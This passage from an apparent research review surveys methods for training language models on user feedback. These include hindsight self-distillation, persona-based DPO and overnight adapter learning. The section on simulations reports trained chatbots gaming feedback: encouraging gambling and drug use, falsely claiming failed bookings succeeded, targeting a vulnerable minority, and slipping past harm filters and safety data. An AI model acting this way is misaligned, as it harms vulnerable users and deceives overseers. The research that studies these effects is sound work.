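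Counting delay in updates also ignores how far each update moves the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the interval between refreshes, $S$, and the learning rate, $\eta$, which sets the size of each update. In models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the boundary between stable and collapsing runs fell at a roughly constant value of $S\eta$. A team that refreshes half as often should therefore cut its learning rate by about half.

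Their results also give a reason not to judge stability from a short run. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time before collapse, so a model that improves for longer may still collapse later.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the time a response ages while the model is writing it, which matters when the response is long, from the time it ages while waiting to be used for training. Refreshing the model more often won't shorten the wait in a long queue. In the paper's experiments, models learned faster under a strict limit on the age of responses than under looser limits.

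These results and Tang and colleagues' shuffling test suggest that responses should come from the current policy or one close to it. For a large model taking small steps, a policy from dozens of updates ago could still be close. A policy from a week ago may not be, since a week could contain a few updates or many thousands.

### What an artificial judge leaves out

In nearly all these experiments, the judge was a program, a reward model or a larger language model. Using these judges makes a controlled comparison affordable but leaves out much of what is difficult about learning from people.

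Christiano and colleagues are an exception, because their main experiments also measured what changed when people replaced a program that judged perfectly. On the robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task where it was better. On most Atari games, human feedback often performed about as well as the program's feedback with 40% fewer comparisons. The likely reasons include mistakes, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours, which left some stages of learning with too few comparisons. One robot's progress became irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule. Online learning from human feedback depends on people being available when comparisons are needed, whereas simulated feedback is always available.

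A simulator can also hide reward hacking. In the DeepMind experiment, the same Gemini-based model made the choices used for training and judged the final policies. If a policy learned to exploit a quirk in that model, its measured win rate would rise. Testing the final policies with real people would show how much of the tenfold gain remains when people are the judges.

A fixed judge also cannot be influenced by the responses it sees. It makes its 200,000th choice by the same rule as its first, however many confident or flattering responses came in between. The experiments therefore test fresh data and better questions, but they do not test co-adaptation. Live products such as Cursor learn from real users, but without the same experimental control.

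Changing preferences could also undermine how the DeepMind method chooses questions, much as they undermine exploration bonuses. The 100 networks' predictions about a familiar comparison could still agree after people had changed their minds about it.

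## Training experiments: turning users' replies into lessons

Training on comparisons requires someone to choose between two responses, but people using a chatbot normally see only one. They correct it, rephrase the request, say thanks or leave, and a developer who wants to train on these reactions has to work out what each one implies about the response.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Qiu and colleagues searched for signs of lock-in. Users often complained about responses but rarely said when they were satisfied. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In another 27%, users retried a request with some feedback, in 5% they retried without any, and in only 1.25% they expressed praise. After the fifth turn, users retried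 with feedback in 83% of messages.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what inflation is, gets four paragraphs about monetary aggregates, and replies "shorter, and no jargon". The reply could mean that this answer was bad, that this person always prefers brief, plain answers, or that everyone who asks this question should get a brief, plain answer.

### How good is the evidence in a reply?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that real users' replies were a noisy source of lessons. They had a stronger model rewrite responses that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting from scratch, and trained on the rewrites. Using the complaint helped on MTBench, a test set of short questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Praise was also unreliable, because users often praised a model for answering an improper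 request. A developer who rewarded every thank-you would therefore also reward breaches of the model's safety rules.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame much of the apparent noise on the graders. They asked two models to repair responses that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B managed 53% and 26%. When only the repair made with the complaint had worked, another model asked to pick the better repair chose the working one only 34% of the time for Gemini's repairs and 54% for Qwen's.

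Some of those errors may be in the labels. On real conversations, human checks of whether a problem had been fixed showed weak agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On responses with planted errors, agreement was high, at 0.81, but the judge still failed to choose Gemini's working repair 45% of the time. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that their reward model preferred rewrites made with the complaint over rewrites from scratch 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. A grader that isn't told the user wanted a short answer will tend to prefer the long one.

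### Sorting reactions into good and bad

The simplest method uses each reply only as a verdict on the model's previous move. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested this with live people. A person described several abstract shapes, and a model that could process images had to select them from a set of ten. After each round of games, a copy of the original model read the transcripts and judged from the person's next message whether each move had been well received. In the best version, the researchers trained the model to imitate only the moves judged well received, using data from every round so far.

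Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. The researchers paid for 7,230 games over four weeks, counting all the versions they tried. To test whether people had just learned to play with the model, they brought back the first version alongside the last one. The first version won 33% of its games, which rules out human adaptation as the main explanation.

This is unusually direct evidence that a loop with real people can work. But the task was narrow, and every game had a right answer that the player knew. Progress stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds, and the researchers think the model probably got worse at other things.

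Reducing a user's reply to a positive or negative verdict discards most of what it contains. "Shorter, and no jargon" would count as negative, and the best version of the method ignores negative examples. If the user liked the second attempt, the model would learn to give that answer after the complaint, but it wouldn't necessarily learn to give it the first time.

### Scoring every word in hindsight

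Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the full text of the reply. They start from the observation that a model can usually improve its answer after reading a complaint, and train it to behave that way without the complaint:

1. The model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and the user replies with $o$.
2. The same model receives the original prompt again, with $o$ attached as a hint about what the user will say.
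3. For each token of the original response, the method compares $p_i$, the probability the model gave token $i$ without the hint, with $q_i$, the probability it gives the same token with the hint:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable, this time without the hint.

Suppose the model gave "aggregate" a 20% probability at its place in the inflation answer, and 2% after reading "shorter, and no jargon". Its score is $\log(0.02/0.20) \approx -2.3$. If "prices" rises from 30% to 60%, its score is about +0.7. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores. When the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the scores stay close to zero.

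On average, these updates have the same effect as minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big]$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before token $i$, and $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the model with the hint, held fixed during each update. This is *self-distillation*, since the model acts as its own teacher. It needs neither a reward model nor a second response.

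The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations with some 50,000 replies. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 46.1%, but Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts. Two Olmo models gained 0.9 and 1.4 points. The conversations came from a subset of WildChat selected for feedback. When trained on a random sample instead, Qwen3-8B still rose to 50.7% on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 points on hard prompts.

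The gains did not come from copying the logged responses, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those responses directly lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%.

The tests of personal adaptation used simulated users. In one, Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. The adapted Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so the model reached 85% after only about three updates. Adaptation worked at least as well as telling the original model the user's preferences outright. When the simulated user reversed its preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

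The same model played the user and judged the results, so the high win rates partly reflect how well the learner suited that particular simulator. Learning a user's tastes from a few dozen replies also carries a risk, because a few dozen malicious replies could teach the model harmful behavior. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their method can't by itself distinguish malicious replies from ordinary ones.

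### Rewriting the answer for a particular user

Jin and colleagues convert replies back into the comparisons that DPO needs. A language model first summarises each user's past conversations as a *persona*, such as "prefers brief answers in everyday language". When the user complains, the model rewrites its response to address the complaint, and the rewrite becomes the preferred response in a pair with the original. The loss is DPO's, except that the persona $p_u$ of user $u$ joins the prompt in the probability ratio:

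$$\rho_u(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, p_u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, p_u)}$$

A second version handles requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 responses, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst form a pair.

For the inflation question, the first version would teach the model that a short, plain answer is better *for someone with this persona*. The model can then limit the lesson to such users, though the training loss doesn't require this. Some of the learning clearly carried over to prompts without a persona, where Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against the original ChatGPT responses rose from 32.5% to 52.0%, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge.

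The baseline that used rewrites made without the complaint reached 46.3%, so the complaint accounts for about six of the 20 points. Filtering the rewrites mattered more. When the researchers kept every rewrite, including those that a reward model scored poorly, the gain on user-based tests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5.

The training data also paired users' messages with responses they weren't reacting to. To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama generate new responses. A user who wrote "shorter" was complaining about ChatGPT's answer, and the Llama answer that replaced it might already have been short. Ten people who judged 50 responses each still preferred the trained models to the original Llama, by 72.6% for the first version and 74.0% for the second. This confirms an improvement but doesn't show how much of it came from users'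 feedback.

### Writing lessons down before training on them

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, add an intermediate step, in which the model writes general lessons in words. It reads the record of an interaction, $\tau_i$, together with its existing notes, $e_{i-1}$, and appends whatever new lesson it finds:

$$e_i = [\,e_{i-1};\, e_i'\,], \qquad e_i' \sim \pi_{\text{extract}}(\cdot \mid \tau_i, e_{i-1})$$

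A fixed copy of the model then acts as a teacher with the notes in its prompt, and the model learns to match the teacher without seeing the notes. The loss is again a KL divergence summed over tokens. Unlike in the hindsight method, the model writes new responses during training, and the notes come from many interactions instead of one reply.

The experiments used two text-based puzzle games instead of human users. The models weren't told the rules, and their only feedback was the game's description of what had happened. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-4B solved 7.5% of the levels at first, 18.2% with the lessons in its prompt and 21.4% after training on them. Raw transcripts helped much less: it solved 10.9% with them in the prompt and 7.8% after training on them. In the other game, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 31.1% with lessons from its own play and 22.7% with lessons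 from a larger model. Repeating the cycle brought further gains.

This method might extract the lesson "give short answers in everyday words" from the complaint about inflation. Training then pairs lessons with situations at random, so that lesson could shape the answer to an actuary's question about bond yields. Random pairing does no harm in Sokoban, where everyone plays by the same rules, but in matters of taste it could make one person's preference the default for everyone.

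### Whose lesson is it?

About half of real feedback may be unsuitable for general training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% was classified as applying to everyone. A human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of these classifications. In one case, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. That is a good reason to change this user's recipe, but not to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

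Collecting more complaints doesn't solve the problem, because the people who complain aren't a random sample. From the personas of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues estimate that 36% prefer concise answers and 50% prefer expansive ones. If 1,000 users with these tastes had a model that gives long answers, only the 360 who prefer concise ones would have reason to complain about length. If a third of them wrote "shorter", the developer would receive 120 requests for shorter answers and none for longer ones, even though more users prefer the long answers. If the developer then shortened the answers, the users who liked the long ones would start to complain. Ordinary comparisons have an advantage here, because a random sample of users choosing between a long and a short answer would show that more of them prefer the long one.

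Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to decide how widely each lesson should apply. Their method splits a reply into parts and sorts each part by its relation to the original task. If $\mathcal{V}(x)$ is the set of responses that fully satisfy the request, and $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ is the subset that also satisfies part $c$ of the feedback, then:

- $c$ is a *Fix* if $\mathcal{V}(x;c) = \mathcal{V}(x)$, so every valid response already has to satisfy it.
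- $c$ is a *Spec* if it selects some valid responses but not all of them.
- $c$ is *Null* if it is vague, unrelated or in conflict with the task.

The same words can fall into different categories depending on the original request. If the user had asked for a 50-word explanation for a ten-year-old, "shorter" and "no jargon" would both be Fixes, because the long answer broke the instructions. If the user had asked only "what is inflation?", they would be Specs. If the user had asked for a technical briefing for a central bank, "no jargon" might conflict with the task and count as Null.

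Fixes and Specs then train two separate *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged model. The Generalist learns Fixes as default behaviour through self-distillation, with only the Fixes as the hint and a loss penalty for drifting from the original model. The Specialist reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with an instruction such as "replace the technical terms". After APPLY, the Generalist revises its answer once.

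With simulated feedback, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on held-out tasks from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole replies reached 49.6. With real feedback, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.8 points on an instruction-following test and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but its win rate on held-out user requests rose by only about one point. Without KEEP examples, which teach the Specialist when to leave an answer alone, the instruction-following score dropped from 69.7% to 57.6%.

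The Specialist gets no information about who is asking. It can learn that certain questions usually call for plainer answers, but it will give a teenager and an economist the same kind of answer if they type the same question. The method can therefore restrict a lesson to certain situations but not to certain people, and a product that does both would still need some record of each user.

### Real replies, simulated replies and repeated updates

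| Experiment | Source of the feedback | Rounds of updating |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Live people playing a game | Six |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, general training | Real conversations, logged earlier with other models | One training run |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, personal adaptation | Simulated users | Small updates over as many as 1,500 interactions |
| Jin and colleagues | Real users' messages with regenerated responses; simulated users for mathematics | One training run |
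| Dong and colleagues | Text-based games | Up to three |
| Li and colleagues | Real logged conversations | One training run |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated users | Two |

Simulated users give much better feedback than real ones. Li and colleagues had a model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, informative about the fault and possible to act on. Simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97% of cases and real feedback in 50%. The gap hardly changed when they compared similar kinds of task, so results from simulations probably overstate what the same method would learn from real users.

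Most of these experiments show that replies are useful, but they don't show that a model should learn from them continuously. In the two-round test, the second round used responses from the updated model and brought further gains, but it also introduced new tasks, so the gains may not be due entirely to fresher responses. Six rounds is also short compared with a product's lifetime, and simulations in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) suggest that early gains can decay over weeks of nightly updates.

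### The conversation, a memory or the weights

A developer can also let the model adapt without retraining it. A user's request, such as "shorter, and no jargon", can stay in the current conversation or go into a stored memory that the system adds to later prompts. Retraining would instead use the request to change the model's weights.

| | Current conversation | Stored memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
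| Persistence | Until the conversation ends | Until someone edits or deletes it | Until further training changes it |
| Privacy | The reply stays in one transcript | Someone keeps a profile of the user | Shared training pools many users' messages |
| Reversibility | Start a new conversation | Delete the entry | Remove an adapter, or retrain |
| Forgetting | The model may overlook earlier instructions | The system may retrieve the wrong entry or none | New lessons may damage other abilities |

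A model can lose track of a user's preference even within one conversation. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on conversations in which a user revealed a preference, talked at length about other things and then asked a relevant question. The model's answers respected the preference 69% of the time. Adding more notes to the prompt also has limits. In Dong and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the benefit levelled off as the notes filled the available space.

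A stored memory helps only if the model can use it. When Jin and colleagues added personas to the original Llama's prompts, its overall win rate fell from 32.5% to 31.3%. After they trained the model on users' complaints with personas, adding personas to its prompts raised the win rate from 52.0% to 54.9%. Training can thus complement memory by building the general skill of adapting to a persona into the weights, while the memory holds the personal facts.

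Li and colleagues compared their method with four memory systems, which scored between 43.0 and 47.5, below unmodified Qwen3-8B at 49.2. The memory systems also required more resources per query than the trained adapters. But the test used new tasks, so general lessons helped more than remembering details such as one person's dislike of jargon, which is what memory systems should do best.

Changing the weights saves space in the prompt, but it can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, a model largely kept its ability to follow instructions when trained on its own responses, but steadily lost it when trained on the teacher's responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught a model three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 simulated interactions for each, and it retained the earlier ones. Undoing a lesson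 is harder, because removing an adapter restores the original model but also removes every other lesson in that adapter, and training towards the opposite preference requires new feedback.

Users don't have to share the same weights, however. Kongsilp studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, each with an adapter that learns overnight from its own user. The conversations don't have to leave the device, and one user's preference for short answers can't affect anyone else's model. But each model has only one person's feedback to learn from, and that person may thank it out of politeness even when it has failed.

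Wang and colleagues propose something between a memory and a weight update. Whenever a user asks for a change, they record the model's internal activations for the first answer, $h_{s,0}$, and for the revised one, $h_{s,1}$. They average the difference over the user's $S$ sessions and add it, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activations $z$ in later conversations:

$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_{s,1} - h_{s,0}\big), \qquad \tilde z = z + \alpha\, v_u$$

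If one user keeps asking for plainer language about different subjects, the subjects should roughly cancel out and leave a direction that corresponds to plainness. In tests with 40 simulated users and new topics, the best version raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model at once, and nobody else's answers change. But the direction is a list of several thousand numbers, which the user can't read and correct as they could a note such as "prefers short answers, no jargon".

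## Simulations: what models learn from user feedback over many rounds

Simulated users make it practical to repeat the cycle of feedback and training for months, and they let researchers train a chatbot on bad incentives without exposing real people to its advice. These simulations have shown that a model can learn to win approval by harmful means, and that a system can count users' politeness as approval and so train the model on its own failures.

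### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, which makes them tempting to train on. To find out where that could lead, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta released that year, on the approval of simulated users. They repeated four steps:

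1. The current model talks to simulated users, whose backgrounds and opening messages Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. No opening appears twice in a run.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each response from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by the probability this model gives each rating, so a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of a 6 count as 8.1.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations receive a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down.
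4. An algorithm called KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only single labelled responses instead of pairs, makes the thumbs-up responses more probable and the thumbs-down ones less probable.

This is periodic training on fresh, on-policy data, so stale feedback can't explain the results. The researchers tried it in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
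| Therapy | Has a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence, and wants to hear that it is fine | Encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, a room or a table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
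| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well, apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem suggested selling medicines from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to hide it from colleagues.

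Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming", because the model mostly exploits flaws in how users already judge responses. It is therefore a form of reward hacking, and only weak evidence about preference influence. The theory of influence incentives suggests that longer horizons make more kinds of influence possible, but the main experiments optimised only one or two turns of conversation. Training on up to ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

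### Targeting a vulnerable 2%

In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad responses. This is implausible for therapy, where many people would value an unwelcome truth, so the researchers mixed two kinds of user. Vulnerable users rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, and the others rewarded sound advice. The model also saw background notes on each user, similar to a chatbot's stored memory. These described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

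Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated vulnerable users about as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share of users.

A small calculation explains why being rare gives them so little protection. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 5, while the others rate encouragement 2 and caution 8. If a share $p$ of users is vulnerable, the average ratings are:

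$$\text{encourage everyone: } 2 + 7p \qquad \text{caution everyone: } 8 - 3p \qquad \text{tell them apart: } 8 + p$$

A model that can't tell users apart does better with encouragement only if more than 60% of them are vulnerable. A model that can tell them apart gains from targeting the vulnerable ones, however few there are. When 2% of users are vulnerable, targeting them raises the average rating from 7.94 to 8.02, a difference that a developer watching overall satisfaction could easily miss.

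The training method also gives rare successes a large influence. If a batch of 160 conversations includes three vulnerable users and the model happens to please all three, their conversations can make up three of the ten thumbs-up examples. In a blog post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of such examples probably matters more than their share. For example, two per cent of a million rated conversations would be 20,000 conversations.

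The model could target vulnerable users even without a note calling them gullible. In some follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made it more careful. When there were no notes and the openings were identical, it guessed who was vulnerable from the conversation itself. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with the others. Deleting user profiles would therefore make targeting less accurate but wouldn't prevent it.

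### Why safety data and filters backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed two public safety datasets into every round of training to keep teaching the model good behaviour. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

Adding safety data to the training improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but the model still encouraged vulnerable users' harmful habits. Even without the safety data, a model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse on these tests than it had before training, because nothing in the test questions resembled the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. A developer could have wrongly concluded from the scores that the model was safe.

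The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in some runs they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and filtering failed in two ways.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. The blog post suggests that the model extrapolated from milder conversations that the filter let through. For example, if users rate sympathy above neutrality, and an excuse above sympathy, the filter may reasonably let all three through. Training on those ratings can still teach the model to encourage harmful behavior, even if it never sees an example of encouragement in training. In the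 therapy setting, the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The model instead learned to discourage users from travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter let these conversations through, although it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Users would probably have discovered a false confirmation when they travelled, but someone who decides not to go may never learn that the tool failed.

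Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one test, they told the model in its instructions that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user painfully, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. The training included no written reasoning, so the distortion came from rewarding the responses alone.

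### Are such users realistic?

The simulation is artificial in several ways. The booking tool always fails, and users who try something harmful have a good experience and then give higher ratings. In three of the four settings, the same Llama model wrote the responses and rated them, so the model may have learned to write responses that Llama rates highly but a person would not.

Williams and colleagues reply that they meant to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Their result requires only a small minority of users who reward bad advice. They expect such users to exist because people enjoy validation, rate a response before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does.

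The reply supports the claim that the effect is possible, but it doesn't settle how likely the effect is in a product, where few people rate anything and vulnerable users may be inconsistent. If only one conversation in a hundred received a rating, the 20,000 examples would shrink to 200.

Real people also reward a milder form of this behaviour. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. With length and three other traits held constant, people rated a conversation about 2.3 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale. The gain for specific, tailored answers was more than twice as large. Models that the researchers had trained for one round on people's earlier ratings were half a point more sycophantic than the others, which is a modest shift and far from encouraging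 drug use. But the problem is not confined to simulations, since OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update of GPT-4o in 2025.

Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later repeated three of the four settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a different algorithm, GRPO. It measured how much more strongly each model encouraged harm, or echoed political views, when a user was vulnerable.

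In the therapy setting, larger models were less harmful (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). In the advice and politics settings, they were more harmful, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Telling the models in the advice setting that they were therapists removed the link between size and harm. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warning signs, such as a therapist's role, but are better at exploiting subtle ones, such as a tone that asks for validation.

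They also found that the larger models stayed less harmful because of safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without this training became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. GRPO may also have limited the harm, because with only five responses per message it mainly reinforces what a model already tends to write. As Williams and colleagues used it, KTO selects the extremes from 160 different conversations, so a rare harmful response can enter the training data.

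This confirms that the effect does not depend on one model or algorithm, and that more capable models aren't uniformly safer or more dangerous. Half of the users in these tests were vulnerable, so the tests did not check the 2% result. None of the models was newer than Llama 3, so it is unknown how the leading models of late 2026 would respond to the same training.

### Learning overnight from the day's work

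Williams and colleagues had a language model score every response, but a deployed assistant may have to infer from a passing remark whether it did its job. Kongsilp simulated 127 deployments, lasting from two weeks to a year, in which a small model made such inferences every night.

Most of the runs used Qwen3 0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, and a version of WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 1,000 products. Each day, the model attempts 30 shopping requests. It has 15 steps per request to search, browse and buy, and the benchmark scores each purchase from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the request. A simulated user then reacts, and a judge selects attempts for training. At night, the model's adapter trains to imitate those attempts and others selected recently. In the morning, the model takes a test of 50 unseen tasks. It scored about 13 out of 100 on this test before this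 training began.

Kongsilp varied the judge:

- The *true outcome* accepts any attempt that the benchmark scores at 0.5 or more. A deployed system wouldn't have this information.
- The *stated verdict* applies a fixed rule to the kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give, such as praise or a complaint. It acts as a reader that never misunderstands anyone.
- In *self-judging*, the model reviews its own steps and decides whether the purchase matched the request. Another version also sees the user's words.
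- The *separate reader* is a second small model that sees the request and the user's reaction, but never the work itself. It scores the reaction as a success or a failure, or calls it unclear, and nothing that happens during a run changes it. Kongsilp built three versions.

| Judge | Users | Average test score on day 14 | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
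| Stated verdict | Plain | 42 | Not tested |
| Self-judging | Plain | 27 | Not tested |
| Self-judging with the user's words | Plain | 23 | 5 after a year |
| Reader, version 1 | Plain | 40 | Not tested |
| Reader, version 2 | Realistic | 23 | Not tested |
| Reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45 | 15 after 60 days |
| No learning | Plain | 14 | Not tested |

Models that judged themselves did well at first, then declined. Those that did so without seeing the user's words averaged 55 after a week, close to the 62 averaged by models that learned from true outcomes. A week later, their average had halved. In the year-long runs, self-judging models that also saw the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and were back at their starting level by day 14. Three of the five ended the year at zero. None of the four adapter designs stopped the decline, including those meant to protect earlier learning.

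The scores measure a narrow skill. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, although its purchases matched the requests slightly less well than before. "Collapse" here means the model stopped buying. A model with subtler skills to gain or lose might behave differently.

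Some of the difference between judges could also come from extra training. With every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt and, if the retry succeeded, additional DPO training on the pair.

### Polite reactions to failure

Version 1 of the reader worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic. When the model bought nothing, they gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. These rates varied with the user's personality. Gemini 3 Flash put their reactions into words.

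Version 2 of the reader was trained on a larger model's interpretations of real conversations, but it still scored polite resignation as satisfaction. In one case, a shopper asked for a pair of loafers and the shopping model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence, and the shopping model was then trained on the failed attempt.

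Three of the five runs learned from between one and three such reactions on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 by the next morning and never recovered. There were so few lessons on the first night that a single bad one could be most of what the model learned. The damage also compounded, because a model that never buys anything produces only failures, and some of its users will thank it for trying. At least 96% of the lessons in those three runs were failed attempts. The other two runs reached scores of 55 and 57.

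Version 3 scores a reaction only after judging that it is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1% of polite complaints and resignations for success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. The improvement may be overstated, since Kongsilp designed version 3 after seeing this failure and put an almost identical example in its labelling guide. The extra caution also reduced the share of plain acceptances it recognised, from 70% to 59%.

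Four of the five runs with version 3 scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth run's score dropped to zero after the model learned from one polite resignation on the first night.

The four good runs then declined too, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the models that learned from true outcomes. This shortage of lessons could explain the decline, although models with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether the shortage alone causes it.

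Using a larger model to interpret reactions won't necessarily solve the problem. The larger, 32-billion-parameter model that taught versions 2 and 3 classified half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, even though it had written them itself.

### Outcomes that users can't see

The shoppers always knew what the model had bought, but in Kongsilp's last experiment the simulated customers couldn't see the database in which the model changed airline bookings and retail orders. The experiment used a customer-service test called τ²-bench. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

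Version 3 of the reader correctly classified such thanks as sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the model completed fell from 23% to 4%.

Even learning from true outcomes lowered the model's overall score, to 13%. About three quarters of its correct lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often, and it appeared to get better at those and worse at retail and telephone support, which it never practised. Models that learned from customers' reactions scored 4% overall, but with only three runs for each judge, the gap could be due to chance. The difference is much clearer on airline tasks, where models that learned from true outcomes completed 35% and those that learned from customers' reactions completed 2%.

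Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Without the true-outcome runs, the correlation was −0.61. Kongsilp points out that the relationship is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from.

The first night is a fairer test because all the models start at about the same level. Among the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. None of the other 13 collapsed. This favours a reader that rejects uncertain reactions, at least at first, though the later fading suggests that rejecting too many may also be harmful.

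### Pleasing the judge and misreading the user

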